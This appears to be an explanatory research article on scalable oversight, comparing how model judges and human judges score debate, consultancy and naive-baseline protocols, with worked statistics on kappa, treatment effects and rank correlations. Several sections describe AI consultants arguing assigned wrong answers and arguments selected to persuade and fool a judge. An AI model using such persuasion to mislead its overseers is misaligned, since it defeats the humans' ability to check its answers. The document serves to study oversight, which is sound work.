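# Agreement on single verdicts and agreement on protocol effects between model judges and human judges

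## Oversight protocols, stand-in judges and two kinds of agreement

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their answers. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF works only as long as the raters can tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true. For cases where they cannot, researchers have proposed oversight protocols, fixed procedures by which a weaker judge decides whether a stronger system's answer is right. They run experiments to find which protocol makes the judge most accurate.

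Such an experiment needs a judge who does not know the answer and an experimenter who does. A judge who could answer unaided would do well under any protocol, and without an answer key nobody could count the judge's mistakes. So experimenters create the knowledge gap artificially. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid a science-fiction story from the judge and showed it to the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, mostly had weaker language models judge stronger ones, on mathematics, coding and logic as well as on hidden texts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose technologies that few lay people know much about. A result found with one kind of gap may not hold for another. Michael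 and colleagues were unsure how far findings with a hidden text extend to differences in reasoning or persuasion.

### One question under three protocols

One question by Carro and colleagues is about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The judge has to choose between two statements. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The other is that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that the idea was not viable.

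Under the naive baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two statements. A judge who remembers Concorde will probably choose correctly, while one who has never heard of it has to guess. The baseline shows how much the judge already knows, so that the effect of this knowledge isn't attributed to the protocol. When the judge is a model, the baseline also gives some warning if the model saw the material in training. Carro and colleagues ran no separate baseline group, but they asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which serves much the same purpose.

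Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In the simplest version, two AI systems state their answers and take turns making statements, then a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. One side's win is the other's loss. They hoped that at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, assuming that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Later experiments usually assign the debaters opposite answers in advance, and many prompt existing models instead of training them to win. They therefore test the more modest claim that reading a debate helps a judge, rather than the claim about equilibrium.

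In the supersonic debate, the two debaters wrote at the same time, and each had three turns of at most a hundred words. One pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and to a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over American territory. The other claimed that research had never produced a reliable aircraft and that nobody can ban a thing that does not exist. From these arguments, a judge who knows nothing about aviation can at least see that the dispute depends on whether such an airliner was flying.

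Consultancy removes one of the advocates. A single AI system, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge may question it before deciding whether to accept that answer. A consultant assigned the false statement about supersonic flight will talk about research programmes and changed priorities. A good judge might ask whether any supersonic aircraft ever carried paying passengers, but if the judge doesn't ask, there is no opponent to bring up Concorde.

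Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person rates an adviser who may be misleading them. A coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, so the two cases count equally in the judge's score. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran every consultancy question both ways and averaged the judge's accuracy across the two. A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores exactly 50 per cent, while one who accepts 90 per cent of the right consultants and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones scores 75 per cent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this design probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, and they would count a clear win over the naive baseline as much stronger evidence for debate.

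The 2023 study by Michael and colleagues was also the first to report that debate helped human judges on a realistic task. Nineteen participants, most of them student debaters, took part in 413 sessions between February and August 2023. When people argued the cases, the judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued them, the judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, and the study detected no difference between the two.

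### Why models sit in for people

Every judge in that study was human, and half a year of work produced a few hundred verdicts. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of annotators' time to collect 6,476 human judgments, only 953 of them in the final test phase. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 candidates to find 68 judges who held the beliefs under study, and each session took about eleven minutes.

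Human judges also remember what they have read, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question about any given story. In a second session on the same story, the participant would have started with what the first had revealed. A model can start afresh every time, so an experimenter can give it the same question under each protocol in turn, swap the order of the answers, and run everything again with a different prompt.

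Kenton and colleagues describe their model judges as "stand-ins for human judges" and give cost and faster iteration as the reasons. Using models let them run a large experiment, with nine tasks of 128 questions each, six protocols and four judge models, which took about five million calls to language models. They could also check whether more rounds of argument, worked examples in the judge's prompt or a different speaking order changed the outcome. With human judges, each of those checks would have meant another round of recruitment. Carro and colleagues set out to use both kinds of judge, but they still analysed only 507 decisions by people, compared with more than 75,000 by models.

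Some researchers instead study model judges because developers may plan to automate oversight altogether. The model would then be the actual judge, and it would need to find the right answers, whether or not it judged as people do. Resemblance to people matters when the model is a stand-in, because conclusions about people are then drawn from data about models. Kenton and colleagues list the absence of human judges as a limitation of their work and suggest a study with people as a next step.

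Researchers often defend using model judges in place of human judges by citing agreement between the two. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges reached high agreement with human judgment, though with systematic biases. How much such agreement supports the substitution depends on whether the judges agree on single verdicts or on the effects of protocols.

### Agreement on verdicts

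An item is one case put to a judge: a question with its transcript under one protocol. The supersonic question supplies one item under the naive baseline, one under debate, and two under consultancy, since the consultant can argue for either statement. Item-level agreement, A, is the share of items on which the model judge and the human judge give the same verdict:

A = (items with the same verdict) / (all items)

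Rahman and colleagues measured agreement on single verdicts. They gave model judges every claim that a person had judged, under the same protocol, and tested the share of matching verdicts against 50 per cent, the rate expected from coin flipping.

Comparisons between human and model judges are most reliable when both read the same text. This is harder to arrange in consultancy, because the judge's questions shape the transcript. If a person and a model each interview the consultant, their verdicts may differ because one asked better questions. Khan and colleagues avoided this in one version of their consultancy by having GPT-4-Turbo ask the questions and showing the finished transcript to a human judge.

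Two judges will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for that. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

Here h is the share of items on which the human judge picks the first of two verdicts, m is the same share for the model, and C is the agreement expected if the two judged independently at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

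Kappa depends on what the analyst calls the "first verdict", so a kappa for judges means little unless its author also states the coding. Suppose each judge is right on 80 per cent of items and they agree on 75 per cent. If the analyst codes verdicts as right or wrong, C is 0.68 and kappa is about 0.22. If the analyst codes the same verdicts by answer position, and each judge picks each position half the time, C and kappa are both 0.50.

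### Agreement on protocol effects

The remaining measures ignore individual items. A condition mean is the average accuracy of one kind of judge under one protocol. Writing H for human judges and M for model judges:

H(debate) = (right human verdicts in debate) / (all human verdicts in debate)

M(debate) follows in the same way from the model's verdicts, and every other protocol has its own pair of means. A treatment effect is the difference between two condition means for the same kind of judge:

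human effect = H(debate) − H(consultancy)

model effect = M(debate) − M(consultancy)

With human debaters, Michael and colleagues found a human effect of 84 − 74 = 10 percentage points. The size of an effect depends on the baseline, so debate may have a large effect relative to consultancy and a small one relative to the naive baseline.

Treatment-effect agreement is the closeness of the model effect to the human effect, in sign and in size. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging the terms gives:

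model effect − human effect = [M(debate) − H(debate)] − [M(consultancy) − H(consultancy)]

Each bracket is the gap in accuracy between the model and people under one protocol. If the model scores eight points below people in both debate and consultancy, the gaps cancel and the model effect is exactly right, even though the model is the worse judge. The model effect is wrong when the gap differs between protocols, which is called differential error.

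Two conjectures, rather than measurements, give reason to suspect gaps of this sort. Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that the usual ways of fine-tuning models favour answering questions directly, and that judging a debate is less familiar to them. That would lower the model's score in debate more than in the naive baseline. Michael and colleagues worry that a model judge might draw on its memory of a story that the experimenter believes to be hidden, since GPT-4 had probably seen their public-domain stories in training. This would raise the naive baseline most, because there the judge has nothing else to go on.

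When an experiment compares several protocols, the rank correlation of condition means describes how similarly the two kinds of judge order them. Rank the protocols by accuracy once for people and once for the model, take the difference d between the two ranks of each protocol, and add up the squares:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (k × (k² − 1))

Here k is the number of protocols, and the formula assumes no ties. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The measure is coarse when there are few protocols. The only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 for three protocols, and 1 and −1 for two, so a "perfect" rank correlation between two protocols means only that people and the model rank the same one higher. The measure also depends only on order, so a lead of one point counts the same as a lead of twenty.

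### What a choice between protocols requires

A model judge can agree with people in three ways. Item-level agreement and kappa measure whether it gives the same verdicts. The rank correlation measures whether it puts the protocols in the same order. Comparing the model's treatment effects with the human ones shows whether it finds effects of the same size.

Which kind of agreement matters depends on the use. A developer who wants a model to replace a person in labeling individual answers needs the model's verdicts to match the person's. A researcher choosing between debate and consultancy needs only the model judge's results to rank the protocols in the same order as human judges' results, or at least to put the same one first.

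A stand-in judge usually has to get the size of the effect right too, because some protocols take more work than others. Debate needs two expert systems where consultancy needs one, although in the study by Michael and colleagues the debates between people were only 68 per cent as long as the consultancies. A gain of two points over the naive baseline may not justify the extra reading, while a gain of fifteen very likely would. The researcher therefore needs treatment-effect agreement, and a high rate of matching verdicts is useful only to the extent that it leads to matching effects.

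## A constructed example: ninety per cent agreement and opposite rankings

Suppose a group of people and a model judge the same 100 debates and the same 100 consultancies, all on questions with two options. When two judges agree on such a question, they are both right or both wrong, and when they disagree, exactly one is right, so four counts fully describe the results under each protocol. The people are right in 80 debates and 70 consultancies, and the model agrees with them on 90 items under each protocol.

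| Items out of 100 | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 71 | 69 |
| Only the human right | 9 | 1 |
| Only the model right | 1 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 19 | 21 |
| Same verdict | 90 | 90 |
| Human right in total | 80 | 70 |
| Model right in total | 72 | 78 |

In debate, nine of the ten disagreements are the model's errors, so it scores 71 + 1 = 72 per cent. In consultancy, nine of the ten are human errors, so the model scores 69 + 9 = 78 per cent. Switching from consultancy to debate therefore changes human accuracy by 80 − 70 = +10 points and model accuracy by 72 − 78 = −6 points. A researcher with human judges would choose debate, while one with the model judge would choose consultancy.

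A researcher could not detect the opposite rankings from the agreement figures. Kappa, with verdicts coded as right or wrong, is 0.73 in debate and 0.74 in consultancy. Researchers rely on values of that size. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) describes a researcher who reports a weighted kappa of 0.7 between model and human ratings and then runs every further test on the model's scores alone. Arawjo says this scenario mirrors recent published work.

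The counts stand for long-run percentages. If each protocol had only 100 items, the human effect would have a standard error of about six points, and a ten-point lead could be due to chance.

### How far off the effect can be

For each protocol, let the model's net error be the share of items on which only the human is right, minus the share on which only the model is right. Items that both judges get right count equally towards both scores, so they drop out when one score is subtracted from the other:

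M − H = (only the model right) − (only the human right) = −(net error)

The error in the treatment effect is the gap M − H in debate minus the same gap in consultancy. Substituting gives:

model effect − human effect = net error(consultancy) − net error(debate)

In the example, the net error is +8 points in debate and −8 in consultancy. The model effect is therefore 16 points too low, at −6 instead of +10.

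Item-level agreement limits the net error without fixing it. Ten disagreements per hundred items can produce any net error from −10 to +10, depending on who was wrong. The net error under a protocol can never exceed the disagreement rate, 1 − A, but the net errors under two protocols can point in opposite directions. In the worst case they add up:

|model effect − human effect| ≤ [1 − A(debate)] + [1 − A(consultancy)]

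With 90 per cent agreement under both protocols, the right-hand side is 20 points, so a human effect of +10 is compatible with any model effect from −10 to +30. Both extremes are possible with the human scores in the table. If every disagreement were a model error in debate and a human error in consultancy, the model would score 70 per cent in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy. In the reverse case, the model would score 90 per cent in debate and 60 per cent in consultancy.

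Agreement therefore guarantees the sign of the effect only when the two disagreement rates add up to less than the human effect. Average agreement has to exceed 95 per cent for an effect of ten points and 97.5 per cent for an effect of five. Agreement of 90 per cent is enough only if the human effect is larger than 20 points. Guaranteeing the size of the effect to within three points takes 98.5 per cent agreement.

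Few judges are likely to agree that closely. If two judges are each right in 80 per cent of debates, each makes 20 errors per hundred, and they would have to make 17 or 18 of those errors in the same debates to agree on 95 per cent of verdicts. The required agreement also depends on the human effect, which a researcher who uses only a model judge doesn't know.

The bound describes the worst case. If the ten disagreements under each protocol split evenly between model errors and human errors, the model effect is exactly right. Its accuracy depends on whether the disagreements lean the same way under every protocol.

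### Errors that depend on the protocol

Another model judge could be right, under both protocols, on 90 per cent of the items that people get right and 10 per cent of those that people get wrong. It would score 72 + 2 = 74 per cent in debate and 63 + 3 = 66 per cent in consultancy. Like the model in the table, it would agree with people on 90 per cent of items under each protocol, but its protocol effect would be +8 points instead of −6.

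Let s be the model's accuracy on items that people get right and f its accuracy on items that they get wrong. If s and f are the same under both protocols, then:

M = f + (s − f) × H, and so model effect = (s − f) × human effect

The model effect has the right sign whenever s is larger than f, and it is smaller than the human effect unless the model agrees with people on every verdict. Some differential error remains here, since the model is six points below people in debate and four points below in consultancy. That reduces the effect by a fifth but cannot reverse it. In the original example, s rises from 89 per cent in debate to 99 per cent in consultancy and f rises from 5 to 30 per cent, and these changes reverse the sign.

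Statisticians know this distinction from the study of measurement error. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, call an error non-differential if it depends only on the true value. In the setting they study, non-differential error in the outcome biases the estimated effect towards zero. For differential error, they use sensitivity analysis to examine how much the estimate would change under different assumptions about the error.

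The same reasoning applies when a model judge compares AI systems. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that a judge who gives one of two scores can recover the true ranking of several systems if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. The guarantee fails with three or more score levels. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), one system always gives middling answers, worth 2, while another gives good answers 60 per cent of the time and bad ones otherwise, averaging 2.2. A judge who consistently mistakes middling answers for good ones gives the first system 3 and the second 2.2, which reverses their order. This problem can arise in oversight experiments that use graded ratings, but not in those that count right and wrong verdicts on two-option questions.

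Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, reaches a similar conclusion about companies that use a model judge to test product changes. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions, the estimated effect is only rescaled, but if its accuracy differs between them, the sign can reverse. Schultzberg adds that testing more items makes the biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

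*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to the bias in an estimated effect. The simulation generated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of an adverse event, with a true coefficient of 1.0 in a logistic regression. Three simulated annotators labelled the records. The first flipped 15 per cent of the labels at random, which made it 85 per cent accurate and gave an estimated coefficient of 0.62. The second missed 25 per cent of the events among treated patients and 1 per cent among untreated patients. It was 93.6 per cent accurate, and the estimate was 0.37. The third missed 3 per cent among treated patients and 30 per cent among untreated patients. It was 93.8 per cent accurate, and the estimate was 1.43. The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the true coefficient, while the other two,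 nearly equal in accuracy, gave larger errors in opposite directions.

A simulation can only show that this is possible, but Yang and Wang also re-scored essays from a real randomised trial, which had tested a literacy programme on 5,494 American first- and second-grade pupils. Trained people had already marked the essays, and their marks gave an effect of 0.44 for essays about social studies. Yang and Wang had eight language models mark the essays with the same rubric. All eight sets of marks showed a positive, statistically significant effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, all below the human estimate. The model whose marks correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, gave a rather modest estimate. The estimate closest to the human one, 0.35, came from a model whose correlation was only 0.65.

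The human marks in that trial are a reference and may contain errors, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, a model standing in for human judges has to reproduce the human result. The trial seems to have involved errors of the kind that shrink an effect, since no model reversed it. In Yang and Wang's other re-analysis, of Russian state television, some models did reverse the original finding. Human coders had found that officials were more likely to receive credit for good economic news, whereas some models' labels implied that they were more likely to get the blame for bad news.

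*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how often errors of this kind change a conclusion when models label text for social research. The risk of a wrong statistical conclusion was about 31 per cent even for the best models tested. Across tasks, the risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent for classifying ideology with some models, and high labelling accuracy did not prevent it. None of the tasks involved an oversight protocol, so these rates do not apply to debate and consultancy.

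High agreement may even make a false result look more convincing. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected model scores produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement on numeric ratings, the risk peaked when agreement was "almost perfect". This is plausibly because a model that closely matches human ratings adds little noise, so a small bias towards one condition can reach statistical significance. For kappa on two-way verdicts, the risk did not follow this pattern, but it remained. Arawjo proposes correcting the model's estimate with a small sample of human verdicts.

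### The right effect with little agreement

A model judge can also disagree with human judges often and still show exactly the same protocol effect. Suppose the model and the humans are each right in 80 per cent of debates and 70 per cent of consultancies, a difference of 10 points, but whether the model is right on an item is independent of whether the humans are. In debate, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. In consultancy, both are right on 49 per cent and both are wrong on 9 per cent, so they agree on 58 per cent. Kappa, calculated on whether each verdict is right or wrong, is zero under both protocols.

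The model effect is still 80 − 70 = +10 points. The model alone is right on 16 per cent of items in debate and 21 per cent in consultancy, and the human alone is right on the same percentages, so the disagreements cancel. A researcher who screened judges by agreement would reject this model and accept the one in the table, which ranks the protocols in the wrong order.

Complete independence is unrealistic, because some questions are hard for everybody. A milder version occurs in any experiment with people. If a researcher replaced the human judges with a second group recruited in the same way, many individual verdicts would change, but the condition means would differ only by sampling noise. The changed verdicts would not mean that the experiment had failed.

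Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found something of this kind in real data. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users read answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. Five model judges compared the same answers. The study used Kendall's tau to measure how well each judge's ranking of the nine systems matched the users' ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

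| Model judge | Kappa with users' votes | Kendall's tau with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Kappa was low for every judge, yet two of them ranked the systems almost as users did. One reason is that each comparison had only one user's vote. If that user had unusual taste, even an excellent judge would disagree with the vote, which lowers kappa. Much of this noise averages out of the ranking over many votes.

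The judge with the lowest kappa also produced by far the worst ranking, so agreement was of some use as an indicator, but five judges are weak evidence for a general rule. Kappa gave little idea of how good a ranking would be in absolute terms, since a kappa of 0.22 went with a tau of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.27 with a tau of 0.89.

### A lower score everywhere, and a lower score for some

A gap between model and human accuracy cancels out of the treatment effects if it is the same under every protocol. In the table, this would happen if the model were wrong in nine of the ten disagreements in consultancy, as it is in debate. It would then score 62 per cent in consultancy instead of 78, and its effect would be 72 − 62 = +10 points.

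Model judges vary a good deal in strictness. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, had six model judges score the same answers from twelve AI systems. Stricter judges gave lower scores but ranked the systems in the same order. However, this compares model judges only with each other, and an unchanged order does not prove that the stricter judges lowered every system's score equally.

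*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with human judges on material closer to an oversight experiment. It used 631 opening speeches from debates on 76 topics. Human expert debaters had given 152 of them, and automatic systems had produced the other 479. Some of these systems combined arguments written by people, while another relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech in support of the topic. Twenty-three language models then rated the speeches under instructions that closely followed the annotators' instructions.

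The stronger models often ranked the speeches similarly to the annotators (Kendall's tau above 0.5 against the average human rating) but gave lower scores. Kappa counts the lower scores as disagreement, whereas tau compares only the order, and the two measures sometimes favoured different judges. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau, so choosing between them by kappa would have selected the one that was worse at ordering speeches.

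The models marked some kinds of speech down more than others, which distorted comparisons between kinds. Qwen-72B, which agreed with individual annotators better than the annotators agreed with one another, gave the human debaters' speeches an average of about 4, much as people did. It gave wholly artificial speeches, such as those from the GPT-2 system, about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Speeches assembled from human arguments lost less. On these averages, the human debaters led the GPT-2 system by about two and a half points in the model's scores, compared with a little over half a point in the annotators' scores.

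That is a treatment effect with the right sign but several times the right size. Errors that are equally common in every condition shrink an effect on a two-way outcome, but here the errors differed between conditions and magnified the effect. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong model judges are more decisive than people and so exaggerate the distance between good and bad speeches. They also point out that averaging fifteen human ratings smooths out individual extremes. When they grouped speeches by source, the model judges did not accurately reproduce the human ranking of the sources.

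The study also shows how such a judge might mislead when nobody checks it. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and five of the best model judges rated them above the speeches by human experts, but no person rated the new speeches. The judges had been much harsher than people on older artificial speeches and about as generous as people on human ones, but we can't infer from either pattern what people would have thought of GPT-4.1's speeches.

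Rating one speech is still a different task from giving a verdict in a debate. The annotators judged how good a speech was, not which of two answers was true, and nobody replied to the speaker. The finding is a reason to look for uneven shifts in oversight experiments, but it doesn't show how large they would be.

### What a rank correlation can show

A researcher who finds that model scores tend to be low might compare only the order of the protocols. This removes uniform shifts in the scores, but it also discards the size of the effects. Suppose that people score 80 per cent in debate, 70 in consultancy and 60 under the naive baseline, and that a model scores 71, 70 and 69. The rank correlation is 1, but debate's lead over the baseline is twenty points for people and two for the model. The model's results would therefore suggest that debate is hardly worth the extra effort.

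The coefficient also counts differences that may be noise as if they were real. If two protocols have true accuracies of 75 and 74 per cent, and each is tested on a separate set of 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used per task, the worse protocol will come out ahead about two times in five. If the two swap places for one kind of judge but not the other, a rank correlation across three protocols falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the judges may not really differ. Across six protocols, the same swap lowers it only to 0.94.

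With few protocols, a model can also match the human ranking by luck. Three protocols have six possible orders, so a random ranking would match the human order one time in six. Four protocols have 24 possible orders, and a random ranking would be a perfect match or an exact reversal with probability 2/24, or about 8 per cent. Even a perfect match on four protocols therefore cannot reach two-sided significance at the 5 per cent level.

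With five protocols, only a perfect match is significant, and with six the coefficient has to reach 0.886, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. A table from the University of Washington gives the same value for six. At that threshold, the squared rank differences can total at most 4, which allows two separate swaps between neighbouring protocols. If the model swaps the first and third protocols, the coefficient drops to 0.77, which is not significant.

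Even a ranking of nine items may be too short to show what kind of errors a judge makes. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with users as often as the real ones did, but on comparisons chosen at random. For every real judge, Kendall's tau fell within the range that these random errors produced in 95 per cent of simulations. The rankings alone therefore could not show whether a judge had systematic preferences, although a separate analysis found that several judges favoured particular companies' systems.

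A significant rank correlation is evidence only that the two orders are related. If a model judge swaps the top two of six protocols, the correlation is still 0.94, which is significant, but a researcher who relied on that judge would choose the second-best protocol.

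## Debate over hidden stories: the same order, different effects

Khan and colleagues ran the first large experiment in which people and language models both judged debate, consultancy and a naive baseline. Both kinds of judge were most accurate in debate and least accurate in the baseline, which gives a rank correlation of 1. However, accuracy was 10 percentage points higher in debate than in consultancy when people judged, and 22 points higher when a model did.

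The experiments ran between November 2023 and January 2024, with models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Current models may judge quite differently, so the accuracies are mostly of historical interest. The comparison between people and models is still a useful test of what a matching order guarantees.

### Stories that the judge could not read

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used only questions about science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their judges were unlikely to have read. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers given only 45 seconds had. They used two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting.

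Debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judge could not. Because a dishonest debater might have invented a passage, a program compared every quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified, though a verified quotation could still mislead. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so both kinds of transcript had a limit of 900 words.

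In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo argued every case. It wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and then GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. This best-of-16 sampling may explain some of the difference between people and models.

The team hired 30 people as judges and trained them for a week on easier questions, with feedback. It then dropped those who agreed least with the other judges or wrote poor explanations, which left 21. It did not select judges by accuracy because a real overseer would have no answer key. The researchers later found that ranking the judges by agreement with the group gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The human results therefore come from a trained and selected group, who were probably better judges than most people.

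The 953 human verdicts in the final test covered 47 questions. Each verdict had its own freshly generated transcript, so two people who judged the same question under the same protocol read different arguments.

The paper labels its question sets inconsistently, so matching the model results to these questions takes some care. The methods section describes a set of 153 questions and another of 47, but an appendix uses the larger set's label for the smaller one. The model accuracies that the paper compares with human accuracies seem to come from the same 47 questions. The human baseline comes from a later experiment, in which people answered 24 questions without a transcript. Debate's advantage over this baseline for human judges therefore depends partly on whether those 24 questions were as hard as the 47.

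### One order and two sizes

The model figures below appear to be for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the model judges.

| Protocol | Human accuracy | Model accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Naive baseline | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

The model judge did 12 points worse than the human judges in both debate and the baseline, so debate beat the baseline by 28 points for both. In consultancy the model did 24 points worse. The extra 12 points explain why debate beat consultancy by 22 points with the model judge and by 10 with human judges.

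For human judges, debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask their own questions (p = 0.048). The effect for model judges is less precise, with a standard error of about eight points if each of the 47 questions counts as one independent debate and two independent consultancies. The difference between the human and model effects is then less than two standard errors, so some of it could be chance. It is more certain that debate beats consultancy for model judges, because it also did so for every model judge on a separate set of 400 questions.

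Khan and colleagues conclude that debate is robust to differences in judges' skill. The matching order supports this, although a match on only three protocols could easily be luck. But a researcher with only the model's results would have underestimated how much consultancy helps people. A single consultant raised human accuracy by 18 points over the baseline, nearly two thirds of the gain from debate, but raised the model's accuracy by only six. The model's results would suggest that the second debater is essential, even though people got much of the benefit without one.

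### How the scale changes the comparison

An effect can also be measured as a share of the possible improvement. People were already right in 78 per cent of consultancies and the model in 54 per cent, so debate could have added at most 22 points for people and 46 for the model. By this measure, people's gain of ten points may be as impressive as the model's gain of 22.

Statisticians often deal with such ceilings by using log-odds. The odds of a correct verdict are the share of right verdicts divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The effect of debate over consultancy then becomes:

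human effect = ln(0.88 / 0.12) − ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 1.992 − 1.266 ≈ 0.73

model effect = ln(0.76 / 0.24) − ln(0.54 / 0.46) = 1.153 − 0.160 ≈ 0.99

The model effect is 2.2 times the human one in percentage points but less than 1.4 times in log-odds.

A simpler alternative is to measure the share of errors that debate removes relative to consultancy. The human error rate fell from 22 to 12 per cent, a 45 per cent reduction, and the model's fell from 46 to 24 per cent, a 48 per cent reduction. On this measure, the two judges agree almost perfectly.

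Khan and colleagues themselves report how much of the gap to an expert judge, who can read the story, each protocol closes:

share of gap closed = (protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

The researchers give 92.5 per cent as the accuracy of a model that can read the story, but don't make clear which question set this refers to. For human accuracy, they cite 89 per cent from QuALITY's creators. They consider this a lower bound because they kept only questions that every reader with enough time answered correctly.

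The four scales give these results, with the effect on the last scale being the difference between the shares of the gap that the two protocols close:

| Scale | Debate over consultancy: people | Debate over consultancy: model | Debate over baseline: people | Debate over baseline: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 22 | 28 | 28 |
| Log-odds | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.59 | 1.23 |
| Share of errors removed | 45% | 48% | 70% | 54% |
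| Share of gap to expert | 34% | 49% | 97% | 63% |

Model and human judges agree exactly on the difference between debate and the baseline in percentage points, but disagree on every other scale. They nearly agree on the difference between debate and consultancy when we count errors removed, but are far apart in percentage points. The last row also depends on the borrowed expert figure. If human experts would have scored 100 per cent, the human entries fall from 34 to 25 per cent and from 97 to 70 per cent.

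This matters when someone tries to predict a human result from a model one. A researcher who knows that people score 78 per cent in consultancy might use the model effect to predict their score in debate. Adding 22 points gives 100 per cent, adding 0.99 to the log-odds gives about 91 per cent, and removing 48 per cent of the errors gives 88 or 89 per cent. The true figure was 88, so removing a share of the errors works best. If the researcher starts from the human baseline of 60 per cent instead, adding 28 points gives exactly 88, while removing 54 per cent of the errors gives only about 82. The scale that works best for one comparison works poorly for the other, and the researcher could not have known in advance which to use.

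A developer who wants to know how many wrong labels a protocol will let through needs the effect in percentage points. But someone who uses an effect measured with one kind of judge to predict the effect with another has to assume that some quantity stays the same, and three pairs of accuracies are too few to test that assumption.

Changing the scale also cannot remove every disagreement in these data. People gained three times as many percentage points from consultancy as the model did, and the ratio is larger on the other three scales.

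### Why the model did badly in consultancy

A judge who believed every consultant would score 50 per cent, and the model judge scored 54. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges tended to believe whatever they read unless given careful instructions. Human judges made different mistakes. The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong human verdicts and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per verdict. In 74 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The judge had trusted the consultant without plausible evidence in only 14 per cent.

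Best-of-16 sampling may have made the model's problem worse, because GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments it found most persuasive and then judged them. This selection helps both sides in a debate, but in a consultancy for the wrong answer it produces an argument chosen to fool the judge, with no opponent to reply. Human judges read arguments chosen in the same way, but arguments that persuaded GPT-4-Turbo would not necessarily persuade them. The protocol effect could therefore be larger for the model partly because the experiment optimised the consultants against it.

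Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. As the number of candidate arguments rose, consultants for the wrong answer became relatively more persuasive to the model judge, and accuracy in consultancy fell. In debate, accuracy rose with the number of candidates, but it rose less when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments. A direct test would use one model to select the consultants' arguments and an unrelated model to judge them, then compare the results with those of human judges.

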